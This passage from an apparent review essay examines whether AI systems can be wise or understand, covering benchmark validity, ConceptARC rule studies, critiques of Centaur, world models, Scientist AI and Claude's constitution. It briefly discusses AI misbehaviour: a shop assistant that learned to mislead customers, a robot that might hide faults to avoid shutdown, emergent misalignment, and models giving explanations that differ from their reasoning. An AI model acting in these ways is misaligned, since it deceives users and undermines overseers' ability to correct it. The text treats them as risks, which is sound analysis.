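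They expect models to learn rules of thumb during training, from experience and from other people. Metacognition is harder to train because ordinary training rewards outputs, not the reasoning behind them. One option is to train a model first to recognise when a situation calls for humility, and then to act humbly. Another is to have the model state its strategy along with its answer, and reward it only if both are right. In Daphne's case, a model that recommends consulting the colleague because "juniors always know their patients better" would get no reward.

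The second option depends on the model actually using the strategy it states. Claude described the school method of addition after calculating a sum another way, and Johnson and colleagues themselves cite evidence that models' explanations often don't match their reasoning. Rewarding stated strategies could therefore teach a model to give wise-sounding reasons for answers it would have given anyway. Testing the model on new kinds of cases would help expose this, because a strategy it really follows should also change what it does there.

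The group suspects that training may not be enough, because a language model predicts one token at a time and doesn't explicitly plan ahead. This argument comes close to the redescription fallacy, and the group acknowledges that models plan to some extent, for instance when choosing rhymes for a poem. Reasoning models can also write down a plan and revise it. But the group's proposed additions could be useful even if the argument is weak. For example, a system could pause and look for outside confirmation when its confidence falls below a threshold, or a separate program could check its reasoning for contradictions.

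### A life, a body and something to lose

Even a system with all of these additions might lack something essential to wisdom. *Practical Wisdom, Extended Rationality, and Human Agency* (Hacker-Wright, 2023) defends the Aristotelian view that practical wisdom enables people to reflect on their lives and direct them towards virtuous ends over time. A chatbot that begins every conversation afresh has no life to direct in this way. An agent with a lasting memory and long-term projects would have something closer to a life, but its projects can fail without the agent being any worse off.

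*Can we Expect AI to be Wise?* (Peschl, Wagenender and colleagues, 2025) argues from the body and lived experience that language models can be wise only to a very limited extent. It borrows the idea of *resonance* from the sociologist Hartmut Rosa, who uses it for a relationship in which people and the world affect each other in a meaningful way. In the paper's survey, 144 people described when they experience resonance, and many mentioned nature, emotions and closeness to others. Their answers show what people mean by resonance, but not whether good advice depends on it. A counsellor on a telephone helpline can advise a caller well without seeing them, though Peschl and colleagues could reply that she is good at it because she can draw on her own life.

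The philosopher Dennis Whitcomb's work suggests a reply to the complaint that a machine can't be wise because it has nothing at stake. He imagines a deeply depressed man who knows how to live well but has no wish to do so and stays in his room. Whitcomb would still take the man's advice to heart and consider him wise. Others answer that there is something irrational about knowing how to live well and refusing to try. A machine with no life of its own isn't refusing anything, so that answer doesn't apply to it. But Whitcomb's example doesn't quite settle whether a machine can be wise, since the man presumably learned what he knows while he still cared.

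Aristotle's claim that only good people are wise raises a harder problem. Groff and Symons (2023) argue in *Is AI Capable of Full Moral Virtue?* that anyone who believes in a power such as *phronesis*, or practical wisdom, must accept that some powers are more than regular sequences of events. On that view, a machine could match a wise person's choices in every case and still lack *phronesis*. No test of behaviour could show whether a machine had it, so the objection is hard to answer and hard to apply to any particular machine.

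A more practical version of the objection is that a swindler also benefits from knowing the limits of his knowledge, seeing things from his victim's perspective and adapting to the situation. Metacognition alone could therefore make a system cleverer in Aristotle's sense without making it wiser. Johnson and colleagues accept that wisdom involves more than metacognition, and that most psychological theories of wisdom include concern for others. They hope that wise metacognition would make AI more cooperative, because people who reason wisely tend to be more concerned with the common good. But people usually have some concern for others already, so we can't assume that the same thinking skills would have this effect in a machine.

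### An adviser with no good of its own

Imagine a program that advises the man with the forgetful mother. It asks what she wants and points out that he hasn't mentioned the friends on her street. It says it can't judge how ill she is and suggests seeing a doctor. It then recommends a short trial stay, because a mistake would be easy to reverse. Families who take its advice rarely regret it, but nothing is good or bad for the program itself.

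Johnson and colleagues could call this program wise, or at least say it has the metacognitive part of wisdom. It handles an intractable problem by choosing suitable strategies and recognising its limits, and their account doesn't require an adviser to have well-being of its own.

Grimm's account gives a less definite answer. If the second kind of knowledge concerns one's own standing, the program can't have it in any interesting sense, because it has no standing to know. But Grimm leaves open whose well-being counts. If a wise person is mainly concerned with the community, the second kind of knowledge is knowing how far the community is from flourishing, and a program might know that. He also suspects that our concept of wisdom is slanted towards humans, since someone who knew only what was good for daffodils wouldn't be wise in general. That slant supports the case for calling the program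 wise, because its knowledge is about human well-being.

Grimm could also compare the program to a wise gardener. He thinks we call gardeners and stock analysts wise because their knowledge resembles knowledge of how to live well, even if they live badly themselves. The program would then be wise about other people's lives without being fully wise. That description seems the most natural, and the man loses nothing by taking the program's advice on that basis.

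Letting the program decide for his mother would be riskier. Its record shows that it gives good advice when its goal is to help the family, but doesn't show what it would do if its developer gave it another goal, such as filling beds in care homes. A merely clever program would not object to that goal, as a good person would, and would find the right words to persuade her.

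## How can a claim that a system understands be tested?

A record of good advice shows only how a program behaves in situations like those on the record. Benchmark scores have the same limitation, but people use them to support much broader claims, for example that a model can reason. Psychologists met this problem long before AI researchers, because nobody can observe a person's intelligence directly. They say that a test has *construct validity* to the degree that it measures the capacity its makers claim.

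A test that gives the same result every time may still not show whether a system understands. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how AI tests fail, points out that a benchmark can reproduce a score exactly while missing much of the ability it is meant to measure.

### What a benchmark score leaves open

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading AI conferences. A team of 29 experts recorded how each benchmark's makers defined the ability they wanted to test, how they chose the questions and what they concluded from the scores.

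| What the makers did | Share of benchmarks |
| --- | --- |
| Defined the ability | 78% |
| Gave evidence that the test measures it | 53% |
| Compared the results with human results | 32% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Almost half of the definitions were of concepts whose meaning is disputed, such as "harmlessness". When two experts assessed the same paper, they agreed only moderately (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and the review leaves out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review.

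When test scores are reported without statistics, readers can't tell whether a difference between models is due to chance. Suppose two models each have an 80% chance of answering any question correctly, and both take a test of 100 questions. Their scores will differ by four points or more about half the time, by chance alone. Ranking one above the other in a table would not be evidence that it is better.

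The choice of questions can also limit what a score shows. At least 27% of the benchmarks relied partly on material that happened to be available. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators and so uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's score on AIME therefore doesn't predict how well the model will do with more awkward numbers.

*Contamination* occurs when a benchmark's questions, or very similar ones, appear in a model's training data. This can happen even when developers act in good faith, because people discuss popular benchmarks all over the internet. Less directly, when many researchers compete on one benchmark, they keep the methods that raise its score and drop the others, so their methods gradually come to fit it. Chen and colleagues connect this with Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure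 once it becomes a target. Benchmark makers can partly protect against these problems by keeping some questions secret.

A benchmark score can be good evidence for a narrow claim but poor evidence for a broad one. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, a generally valid test of school mathematics, although models did significantly worse on a new set of similar questions, probably because of contamination. They are less sure what it shows about "logical reasoning", since the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic.

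Some test questions are faulty. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, wrote a program that generates coloured-grid puzzles like those in ARC-AGI, and checked 1,600 of them by hand. In 6.2% of the puzzles, the rule was inconsistent or the examples didn't settle what it was. The group corrected these, but not every benchmark gets such a check, and Epoch had to correct many FrontierMath problems after publishing them. Faulty questions matter most when scores are high. If 6% of a test's questions have no fair answer and a model scores 90%, faulty questions may account for more than half of its errors.

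Even when a test's questions are sound and secret, a system can score well by using a shortcut, as BERT did when it relied on the word "not" to choose answers. To detect shortcuts, researchers need to find out how a system reached its answers.

### Right answers from the wrong rules

One way is to ask the system to explain the rule behind its answer. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, gave three reasoning models 480 puzzles from ConceptARC, a collection of grid puzzles meant to be easy for people. Each puzzle is built around a simple concept, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". The models had to produce the final grid and state the rule in words. The researchers sorted the rules by hand into those that captured the intended idea, those that fitted the examples through an unintended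 pattern, and those that didn't fit the examples.

In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row, and a human participant gave that as the rule. Claude Sonnet 4 received each colour as a number, and its rule was to find the numbers that occur least often and return the second smallest of them. This rule fits all the examples and gave the right answer, but the numbers were arbitrary labels, so it could fail if someone relabelled the colours.

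The models tried the puzzles once as text and once as images, with access to Python programming tools in both cases.

| Model | Text: correct grids | Text: share of correct grids with an unintended or wrong rule | Images: correct grids | Images: intended rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 76% | 27% | 29% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 27% | 6% | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 19% | 7% | 14% |

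People got 73% of the grids right, and only about 7% of their correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule. On accuracy alone, o3 looks slightly better than people, but it found the intended rule less often. When the puzzles were shown as images, accuracy understated how often the models found the intended rule. They often stated it but failed to draw the grid, partly because they misjudged its size.

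The comparison with people has two weaknesses. The researchers couldn't classify about 19% of the rules that people gave for correct grids. People also saw pictures, and they might look for patterns in the digits too if they had to work from rows of digits. Beger and colleagues accept that nobody has tested this. They reply that others have used high scores on the text version as evidence of humanlike abstraction, and that the new results undermine this inference whatever people would do with digits.

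The rule a model states may also differ from the method it used. Claude, for example, described carrying the 1 in an addition problem, though it had added the numbers another way. Beger's group found that the stated rule matched the model's grid in over 90% of the cases they checked. This agreement makes the rules more credible, but a model could also work out the grid first and then find a rule to match.

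Testing the same rule on many new grids avoids this problem. ConceptARC has only three test grids for each rule, while Mondorf and colleagues used ten. The best of the freely downloadable models they tested got 63% of the grids right, but every model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. If a model had an independent 63% chance of getting each grid right, it would get all ten right only about 1% of the time (0.63¹⁰ ≈ 0.01). The models therefore seem to have found a dependable rule for some puzzles and something less dependable for many others.

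### Centaur and the letter J

Another way to look for shortcuts is to remove the information a system needs to do the task properly. If it still does well, it must be using something else. Critics applied this method to Centaur, a language model that a team led by Marcel Binz trained to predict what people do in psychology experiments. According to Helmholtz Munich's *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think*, the training data contain over ten million decisions by more than 60,000 people in 160 experiments. Even a critical commentary, *Centaur*, reports that the model predicts people's responses better than existing cognitive models in 159 of the 160.

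In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) chose the four tasks on which Centaur had done best. In one, people learn which trees grow well in two gardens. They press I to plant a tree or J to reject it, and then find out how many points they won or missed. Centaur reads the instructions and a record of one person's earlier rounds, and predicts that person's next choice. Its score depends on −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the person's actual choice. A probability of 80% scores 0.22 and one of 50% scores 0.69, so lower is better.

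The two researchers tried three changes:

- They deleted the instructions but kept the record of the rounds.
- They replaced the instructions with an order to output J every time, whatever else the text said.
- They deleted everything except the choices, leaving a list such as J, J, I, J.

With the first two changes, Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised cognitive models on all four tasks. When it was given only the list of choices, it did so on two. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand the instructions and relies on statistical cues instead.

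Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reported that the researchers had told Centaur to "choose option A" and that it kept choosing the correct answers. This overstates the result. The instruction named the letter J, and the score measured how well Centaur predicted the choices of people, who often choose badly. Its predictions became significantly worse after every change to the text, so it made some use of the original.

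The order to output J is the least convincing of the three tests. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality* (2026) argues that Centaur reads the beginning of a story about a participant and predicts how the story continues, rather than taking part in the experiments itself. If the story opens with an order to press J every time, and the participant then presses I in several rounds, a reader who understood every word would expect the participant to keep ignoring the order.

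Deleting the instructions also proves little, because the record of the rounds still includes how leafy each tree was and how many points it would have earned. A careful reader could work out the task from that.

The result from the list of bare choices is harder to dismiss. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) points out that when people judge something from several cues, removing the cues leaves only a series of numbers and no basis for a judgment. A model that still predicts well must be using patterns in the series, such as a person's tendency to repeat the last choice. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu also found that Centaur could beat cognitive models without any description of the task, and that it did worse than those models on other tasks when Xie and Zhu removed the earlier choices.

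People do repeat themselves, so Centaur's use of such patterns isn't a mistake, but the patterns don't explain how anyone decides which tree to plant. Centaur also predicted the behavior of people whose data its developers had held back from training. That doesn't help much, because those people took part in the same experiments and probably had the same habits.

*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) describes a more demanding test, in which Centaur had to make the choices itself instead of predicting the next choice in a person's record. One task, which was not in its training data, was a card-sorting game where the player has to discover a hidden rule that later changes without warning. Centaur stuck to the old rule much more often than people do. If it had learned how people handle such tasks, it should have adapted more like they do.

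Centaur's developers had not replied to Live Science's questions about Liu and Ding's critique by the time it published. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute told the site that the critique doesn't refute the wider project, since it covers four tasks and Centaur still does best with the full text, but that it shifts the burden of proof. That seems fair for the claim that Centaur captures human thinking, though the claim that it predicts human choices well still stands.

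### Learning from babies and horses

In her 2026 interview with Quanta Magazine, Melanie Mitchell sets out six principles for assessing machine cognition and recommends adapting the methods psychologists use with babies and animals, which can't explain their own thinking. She cites the horse Clever Hans as a cautionary example. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst had people ask Hans questions to which they didn't know the answers, and Hans began to fail, which showed that he had been relying on cues from the questioners. Pfungst kept the task and removed the unwanted cue. A thorough investigation would also do the reverse, as Liu and Ding did, by removing the task and keeping the possible cues.

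Babies can't tell researchers whether a sentence sounds right or an event is possible, so researchers measure more basic responses, such as how long a baby looks at something. Millière and Buckner describe a similar method for testing grammar in language models. Researchers take sentences that differ in only one respect and compare the probabilities the model gives to a correct and an incorrect next word. They do this instead of asking the model to judge a sentence, so that they don't confuse knowledge of grammar with the ability to talk about it.

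Animal researchers can also control what a subject has experienced before the test, which is rarely possible with people but is possible with small language models. In one experiment that Millière and Buckner cite, Ahuja and colleagues (2025) trained models only on text in which every verb stood next to its subject. The models still chose the right verb form when many words separated the two, which they can't have copied from examples in their training text.

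The test conditions also have to suit the subject. A dog that ignores its reflection may recognise itself by smell, and a mirror test would miss that. As a test of abstraction, the image version of ConceptARC was similarly unfair to the models, because poor vision hid some of the rules they had found. Altered tasks can be unfair too, because a change that looks trivial to a person may create a new difficulty for a machine.

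A common mistake, which Cameron Buckner calls *anthropofabulation*, is explained by Chen and colleagues as measuring AI against a biased, idealised picture of human performance. Someone who dismisses o3 because it got a quarter of the ConceptARC grids wrong makes this mistake, since people got about as many wrong. Giving people the same test under the same conditions avoids it, but two thirds of the benchmarks in Bean's review lacked such a comparison.

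Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf warn against another mistake, dismissing a competence because it works differently from ours. The network that adds on a clock face uses trigonometry, which no child would think to do, but its method works for every pair of numbers on that clock. By the same reasoning, Claude's grid-puzzle rule about the second smallest number is bad because it depends on arbitrary labels, not because the puzzle's designer didn't intend it. An unintended rule that kept working on new grids, whatever the labels, would deserve more credit than it gets under Beger's classification.

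### Does model M understand Newtonian gravity?

Chen and colleagues' procedure for assessing a claim about understanding has five steps:

1. Specify the system.
2. Specify the target, the thing it is supposed to understand.
3. Choose an account of understanding, including any requirements about history or experience.
4. Check whether the evidence suits that account and supports so broad a claim, and narrow the claim if it doesn't.
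5. State whether the system understands the target.

Suppose a company announces that its model M understands Newtonian gravity.

For the first step, we choose one version of M, identified by its release date, with fixed weights. It may write out its reasoning but has no internet access or other tools. If it used a physics simulator, a success might be due to the simulator rather than M.

The target is the law that two bodies attract each other with a force proportional to the product of their masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them, and the law's implications for motion. It doesn't include Newton's biography, air friction or Einstein's later theory.

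For the third step, we could use Woodward's "what if" account, which treats understanding as an ability, so answers to the right questions can count directly. We could add a model-based requirement that M use the same internal mechanism for planets, moons and falling apples. We won't require experience, because understanding orbits doesn't depend on feeling anything.

The behavioural test has to go beyond textbook questions. We could ask M about imaginary worlds in which gravity weakens with distance at a different rate. Suppose a planet at distance r accelerates towards its sun at k ÷ rⁿ, where k is a constant and n is 2 in our world. For a circular orbit, we can repeat the steps that led from Newton's laws to Kepler's and find that the length of the year is proportional to r^((n+1)/2).

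| How gravity weakens | n | Length of the year if the distance doubles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In proportion to distance | 1 | 2 times as long |
| With the square of distance (our world) | 2 | 2.83 times as long |
| Faster than in our world | 2.5 | 3.36 times as long |

A model that has only memorised Kepler's law will output 2.83 every time. We should ask about each world in several ways, with unfamiliar names and irrelevant details, and test M's arithmetic separately so that we don't mistake calculation errors for a failure to understand the physics. Physics students should take the same test, because it would be unfair to require ten right answers out of ten only from M. Someone who gets each question right 95% of the time will get all ten right only about 60% of the time.

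Mechanistic evidence would come from probes and interventions. If some internal state represents the distance between two bodies, doubling the distance it represents should reduce M's predicted force to a quarter. The same change should work for a moon and for a planet. Accurate orbit predictions are not enough, since Vafa's network made them without having learned Newton's law.

Evidence about M's history has two uses. If our account of understanding required a certain kind of history, we would ask whether M's training connects it with real falling and orbiting bodies, perhaps through the writings of people who measured them. Under any account, we need to know whether M has practised on problems like ours. If its developers trained it on thousands of questions about imaginary force laws, good answers would be weaker evidence of how far its ability extends, and we would need a new kind of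 question.

A sixth step worth adding is to say in advance what would count against the claim. Otherwise the fourth step allows a company to narrow the target after every failure until the claim fits whatever M can do. The claim about M's ability would be refuted if M kept answering 2.83 in worlds where that is wrong, even though its arithmetic was sound and most of the students succeeded. The claim about its internal mechanism would be refuted if M used unrelated mechanisms for planets and moons, so that changing one never affected the other. Failing to find a common mechanism would not refute the claim, because the researchers may have looked in the wrong place.

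Suppose M does as well as the students on circular orbits but fails when three bodies pull on one another, and nobody has yet examined its internal states. The company should then withdraw its announcement and claim only that this version of M, without tools, can work out how circular orbits depend on the force of gravity about as reliably as a physics student.

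## What do these accounts imply for building AI systems?

A company that wants to improve model M has to decide what M lacks, and each account of intelligence or understanding suggests a different design. Some of these designs have produced working systems, while others are still mostly proposals.

### Learning to predict the world

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who left Meta to found AMI Labs, thinks language models lack a model of the physical world. In The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026), he points out that a teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice, while fully autonomous cars still don't exist. He concludes that language turned out to be easy compared with the real world, because most of what happens there is much less predictable than text.

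A program that predicts a video pixel by pixel has to guess how every leaf on a tree will move. LeCun's alternative, the *joint-embedding predictive architecture* (JEPA), predicts only a summary of what comes next. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, describe a small version that works as follows:

1. An encoder turns a camera picture into a list of 192 numbers.
2. A predictor takes this list and an action, such as moving an arm to the left, and predicts the list for the next picture.
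3. Training compares the prediction with the encoder's list for the real next picture, and adjusts both networks to reduce the difference.
4. A penalty keeps the lists varied. Without it, the encoder could give every picture the same list, which would make the predictions perfect and useless. Researchers call this *collapse*.
5. To plan, the system encodes a picture of the goal, predicts where many sequences of actions would lead, and picks the one that ends closest to the goal. It carries out the first few actions, looks again and makes a new plan.

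Training minimises

loss = ‖ẑ − z‖² + λ × SIGReg(Z)

where ẑ is the predicted list and z the real one. SIGReg measures how far all the lists together, Z, depart from a bell-shaped cloud that spreads equally in every direction, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. To see how planning works, imagine lists of only two numbers and a goal at (5, 1). If one plan should end at (4, 1) and another at (5, 3), their squared distances from the goal are 1 and 4, so the system picks the first.

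Maes and his co-authors also tested whether the system's predictions go wrong when events break the laws of physics. Its prediction error rose sharply when an object jumped to a random place, but not significantly when an object changed colour. This suggests that it had learned something about how objects move, though only in three simple simulated environments.

### From simulated mazes to robot arms

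In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained a much larger system on over a million hours of internet video, then on less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. They tested it on arms in two laboratories that didn't appear in the training data. According to the Italian article *Meta, l'IA che prevede il mondo* (2026), it completed 65 to 80% of the tasks that required picking up an unfamiliar object and putting it somewhere else. Predicting summaries also made planning faster. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports that the system planned each action in about 16 seconds, compared with about four minutes for a system that generated video.

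For these tasks, however, Assran and colleagues showed the robot a picture of the object in its grip and another of the object near its destination, as well as the final goal. The system moved from one picture to the next after a fixed number of steps. So people had already divided the task into parts, which is much of what planning a long task involves.

In *H-JEPA*, Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026) tried to make the system do this itself by stacking several JEPAs. The top one predicts far ahead in coarse steps, and its predictions become goals for the one below. In a simulated maze that a four-legged "ant" has to cross, using three levels raised the success rate from 18% to 73%. The upper levels kept track of where the ant was but lost the position of its legs, which isn't needed to plan a route.

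But a system can also discard the wrong details. When Zhang and colleagues used videos of real robots in many different rooms, the original method failed completely. The room was easier to predict than the arm, so the encoder represented the room and left out the arm. Learning to predict doesn't by itself ensure that a system keeps the details its task requires. The group fixed the problem by also training the system to infer the action taken between two successive summaries. With this fix, the stacked system's plans followed a human operator's movements more closely than a single-level system's did, but the group made this comparison on recordings and hasn't yet tried the plans on a physical robot.

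The evidence on how well such systems cope with unfamiliar conditions is also mixed. In *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026), planners had to work from corrupted or partly blocked images. A planner that used V-JEPA 2.1 succeeded in 83 of 180 attempts, compared with 12 and 1 for planners based on two other kinds of video model, but it still failed more than half the time. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), including LeCun, warn in *stable-worldmodel* that the usual tests stay close to the training conditions, so success may only show that a model has found convenient correlations.

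AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 and had no product by early June, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026), which is unsurprising for a company doing basic research. The results so far support LeCun's claim that predicting summaries is a good way to plan physical actions. They give much weaker support to his claim that language models can't lead to humanlike intelligence, because the success of one approach doesn't show that another can't work. Othello-GPT, after all, learned a usable model of a board only from lists of moves.

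### Learning from consequences

A system that learns from recorded videos still learns from what others did. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that AI will need to learn mainly from the results of its own actions, because human data can't take a system far beyond what people already know. They propose agents that learn continuously over months or years and whose rewards come from measurable effects in the world instead of a person's opinion of a proposed action.

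Suppose an AI writes cake recipes. If an expert rates the recipes by reading them, the AI learns what the expert *expects* to taste good. If people bake the cakes and report how they taste, the AI can discover a recipe that the expert would have rejected. Judging by actual results might also have helped Liang's shop assistant, which learned to mislead customers. A reward based on whether the television really had 8K resolution would have given it no reason to lie about the resolution.

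This design also suits the accounts on which understanding needs the right history, since the agent has direct contact with what it learns about. Chen and colleagues describe a trade-off in using computer-generated training data instead. Such data can improve a system's performance but weaken its connection to the real world, and models trained repeatedly on other models' output can break down.

Part of the proposal is already standard practice, since reasoning models train on problems with checkable answers. However, a proof checker gives feedback immediately and takes little compute, while the effects of a new cancer treatment may take years to appear. The models' weights also stop changing when training ends, so the models don't yet learn continuously as Silver and Sutton propose.

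A measurable reward can still be the wrong one. A health assistant rewarded for its user's step count may recommend a long walk to someone with an injured knee. Silver and Sutton suggest that users' feedback could adjust which measurements count. Users would report the knee pain, but not damage that nobody notices until later. People also have fewer chances to intervene when an agent acts on its own for months.

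### Searching for programs

If intelligence is efficient learning, as Chollet holds, developers should build systems that need less experience rather than give them more of it. He would have the system write a short program that explains a few examples, then run that program on new cases. A computer can quickly discard most candidate programs because any that fails on even one example must be wrong, though a program that reproduces all the examples may still be wrong.

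The search is difficult because there are so many candidate programs. With 100 basic operations, such as "mirror the grid" or "recolour the largest shape", there are 100⁶, or a trillion, programs of six steps. Chollet therefore wants to combine the search with a neural network that predicts which operations are promising. If the network could narrow the choice to five at each step, the search would have only 5⁶ = 15,625 programs to check.

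Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) works in a similar way. A language model proposes changes to a program, another program scores the results, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method uses when applied twice.

In 2026, though, general language models such as GPT-6 Astra got the top scores on Chollet's own tests. This could mean that the separate search was unnecessary. Chollet suggested in late 2024 that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was itself searching over programs, written as steps in ordinary language. If he is right, reasoning models confirm his view. But "program" then covers almost any sequence of thoughts, and it is hard to say what result would count against him.

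Program search also needs something to check candidate programs against, such as a set of solved examples. A nurse who senses that a patient is getting worse has no such set, and even if she did, many different programs might fit it.

### Giving a machine something to lose

Smith thought a system has to care whether it is right. One way for engineers to apply this is to build machines that can be harmed by their own mistakes, as Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio propose in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019). Homeostasis is the process by which living things keep conditions such as temperature and blood sugar within the limits they need to survive. Damasio, a neuroscientist, thinks feelings evolved as a sense of how well the body is doing this.

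Man and Damasio would build robots from soft materials full of sensors, so that the robots could detect damage and would have to act to avoid it. Engineers usually try to make machines tougher, but this design makes them vulnerable on purpose. The satnav that directs a driver over a washed-away bridge is unaffected by its mistake, whereas a delivery robot that water could destroy would have a reason to check whether the bridge on its map was still there.

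A programmer could imitate this with a number. Suppose a robot's target charge is 80% and its "discomfort" is the square of the distance from that target. Discomfort is 400 at 60% charge and 100 at 70%, so if the reward is the drop in discomfort, charging from 60% to 70% earns 300. A sceptic will say that this is an ordinary reward labelled "discomfort". The proposal is more interesting if what is at risk is the machine's own ability to function.

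Man, Damasio and Hartmut Neven built a simple homeostatic system in *Need is All You Need* (2022). Their neural network classified pictures of digits or clothes, and both the pictures and its classifications affected its learning rate. It adapted better than an ordinary network when the correct labels kept changing, and its advantage was greatest when they changed fastest. This suggests that vulnerability can help a system detect when what it has learned no longer applies. The result doesn't show that anything mattered to the network, and no one seems to have built a homeostatic system large enough to test the idea seriously.

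Success would also bring risks. Having something at stake gives a machine a reason to know the truth, but it can also give the machine a reason to hide it. For example, a robot that needs to keep running has a reason to hide a fault if its owner would switch it off for repairs. Man and Damasio hope that a robot with feelings could also have empathy, but empathy would have to be built too. If the feelings were real, we might also have moral obligations to the robot. Chen and colleagues raise this problem for any attempt to build machines whose understanding depends on experience. It is a strong reason not to pursue such a design merely to get more accurate answers.

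### A scientist with no goals

Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, takes the opposite approach in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), where he and his co-authors propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without having goals of its own. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use them to answer questions with probabilities. While an ordinary language model learns to continue its training text, this system would treat each sentence in the text as something a person wrote, possibly but not necessarily because it is true.

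To answer a question, the system should consider every plausible theory, not just the best one:

P(claim | data) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(claim | theory, data)

Bengio's group proposes using Scientist AI as a guardrail that weighs the risk of another system's actions across competing theories. Suppose an AI agent at a hospital tries to change how a pump doses a drug. One theory of how the pump works has a probability of 70% and implies a 1% risk of harm. Another has a probability of 30% and implies a 20% risk. The overall risk is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.067, or nearly 7%. If the hospital accepts at most 5%, the guardrail should block the change. A system that used only the more likely theory would estimate the risk at 1% and allow it.

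The equation is very hard to calculate because there are endless possible theories. Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in 2025 to develop the idea, but no full-scale version appears to exist. An approximation might also fail in unfamiliar situations, where a guardrail is most needed, if the system hasn't generated the right theory.

It may also be difficult to keep such a system free of goals. Anyone could ask it which action is most likely to make them rich, take that action, and ask again. The system and its user would then pursue a goal together, even if the system alone had none. Its predictions can also affect the events they predict, as when a forecast of a bank's collapse causes the collapse. Training would have to ensure that the system doesn't learn to prefer such self-fulfilling predictions.

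Bengio's design drops Smith's condition that the truth must matter to the system. This seems a good tradeoff for a source of information, because a system with no stake in whether the pump is safe has no motive to mislead us about it.

### Training judgment

If AI systems lack wisdom, a list of rules won't give it to them, because a wise person knows when a good rule doesn't apply. Johnson's group proposes training metacognition to develop this judgment. Anthropic has taken a broader approach with its language model Claude. The constitution it published in January 2026 describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have, and generally relies on good judgment rather than strict rules.

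Anthropic's constitution for Claude says that rules make behaviour predictable, make violations easy to spot, and are harder to talk a model out of. But rules can't anticipate every situation, and Anthropic worries that following them rigidly can teach a model other things too. A model that must always recommend professional help when someone discusses their feelings, even when this doesn't help the person, might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person. The constitution therefore gives reasons for most of its guidance. Anthropic also has Claude use the document to write training examples and rank possible answers.

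Anthropic's constitution for Claude leaves much to judgment, but it includes a few absolute prohibitions, such as a ban on helping anyone create weapons capable of mass casualties. Anthropic also asks Claude, for now, to put not undermining human oversight above its own ethical views, because training is imperfect and a model with bad values might be confident that they are good. This is a sensible precaution, but it means Anthropic doesn't yet fully trust the judgment it is trying to train.

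*Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023), by Sandipan Kundu and colleagues, many of them at Anthropic, offers some evidence that broad guidance can work. Large models in the study learned fairly harmless behaviour from the single principle of doing what is best for humanity, but more detailed principles still gave better control over particular harms.

Evidence also supports Anthropic's worry about what models learn from narrow training. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code without warning the user. Some of the models gave malicious answers on unrelated subjects, such as saying that AI should enslave humanity. This didn't happen when the requests in the training data said the insecure code was for a computer security class. The code was equally insecure in both cases, so the models must have learned something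 from the apparent reason for writing it.

Neither study shows that Claude is wise. Avoiding malice is a much lower standard than wisdom, and a model could pick up the constitution's tone without its judgment. A better test would be to train two copies of a model, one on rules and one on the reasons behind them, and give both new dilemmas in which following the rule would be a mistake. The test should also include people who try to argue the models out of good rules, since judgment is most likely to do worse than rule-following in those cases.

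### Should developers aim at understanding at all?

An engineer might reply that it doesn't matter whether a system understands anything as long as it works, just as a lift doesn't need to understand gravity. Chen and colleagues accept this for tools, where understanding may be only a means to performance.

The reply is most convincing for a tool whose uses we can test in advance. If a factory only drops parts for one, two or three seconds, LOOK-UP's table is all it needs. The reply is less convincing for a general assistant, because nobody can test every request that millions of people will make. Developers have to judge from the cases they tested how the system will do in the rest, and it helps to know whether the system relies on a principle or a shortcut. So even developers who value understanding only for the sake of performance couldn't ignore it.

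How a system produces its results matters when people study it to learn something. Researchers have examined the chess program AlphaZero to find ideas about chess that human players had missed. They would have learned much less from a program that won just as often by looking up moves in a gigantic table.

Social partners are the hardest case. Chen and colleagues mention research on an "artificial empathy paradox," in which people value an empathetic message less once they know an AI wrote it, even though the words are the same. Someone who wants a companion may want to be understood as well as to get good replies. Developers can partly meet that want by letting the system remember its history with the person, but they can't honestly promise shared feeling and shouldn't design the system to suggest that it has any. Most students using an AI language tutor would probably be satisfied with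 good performance alone.

### Smith's warning

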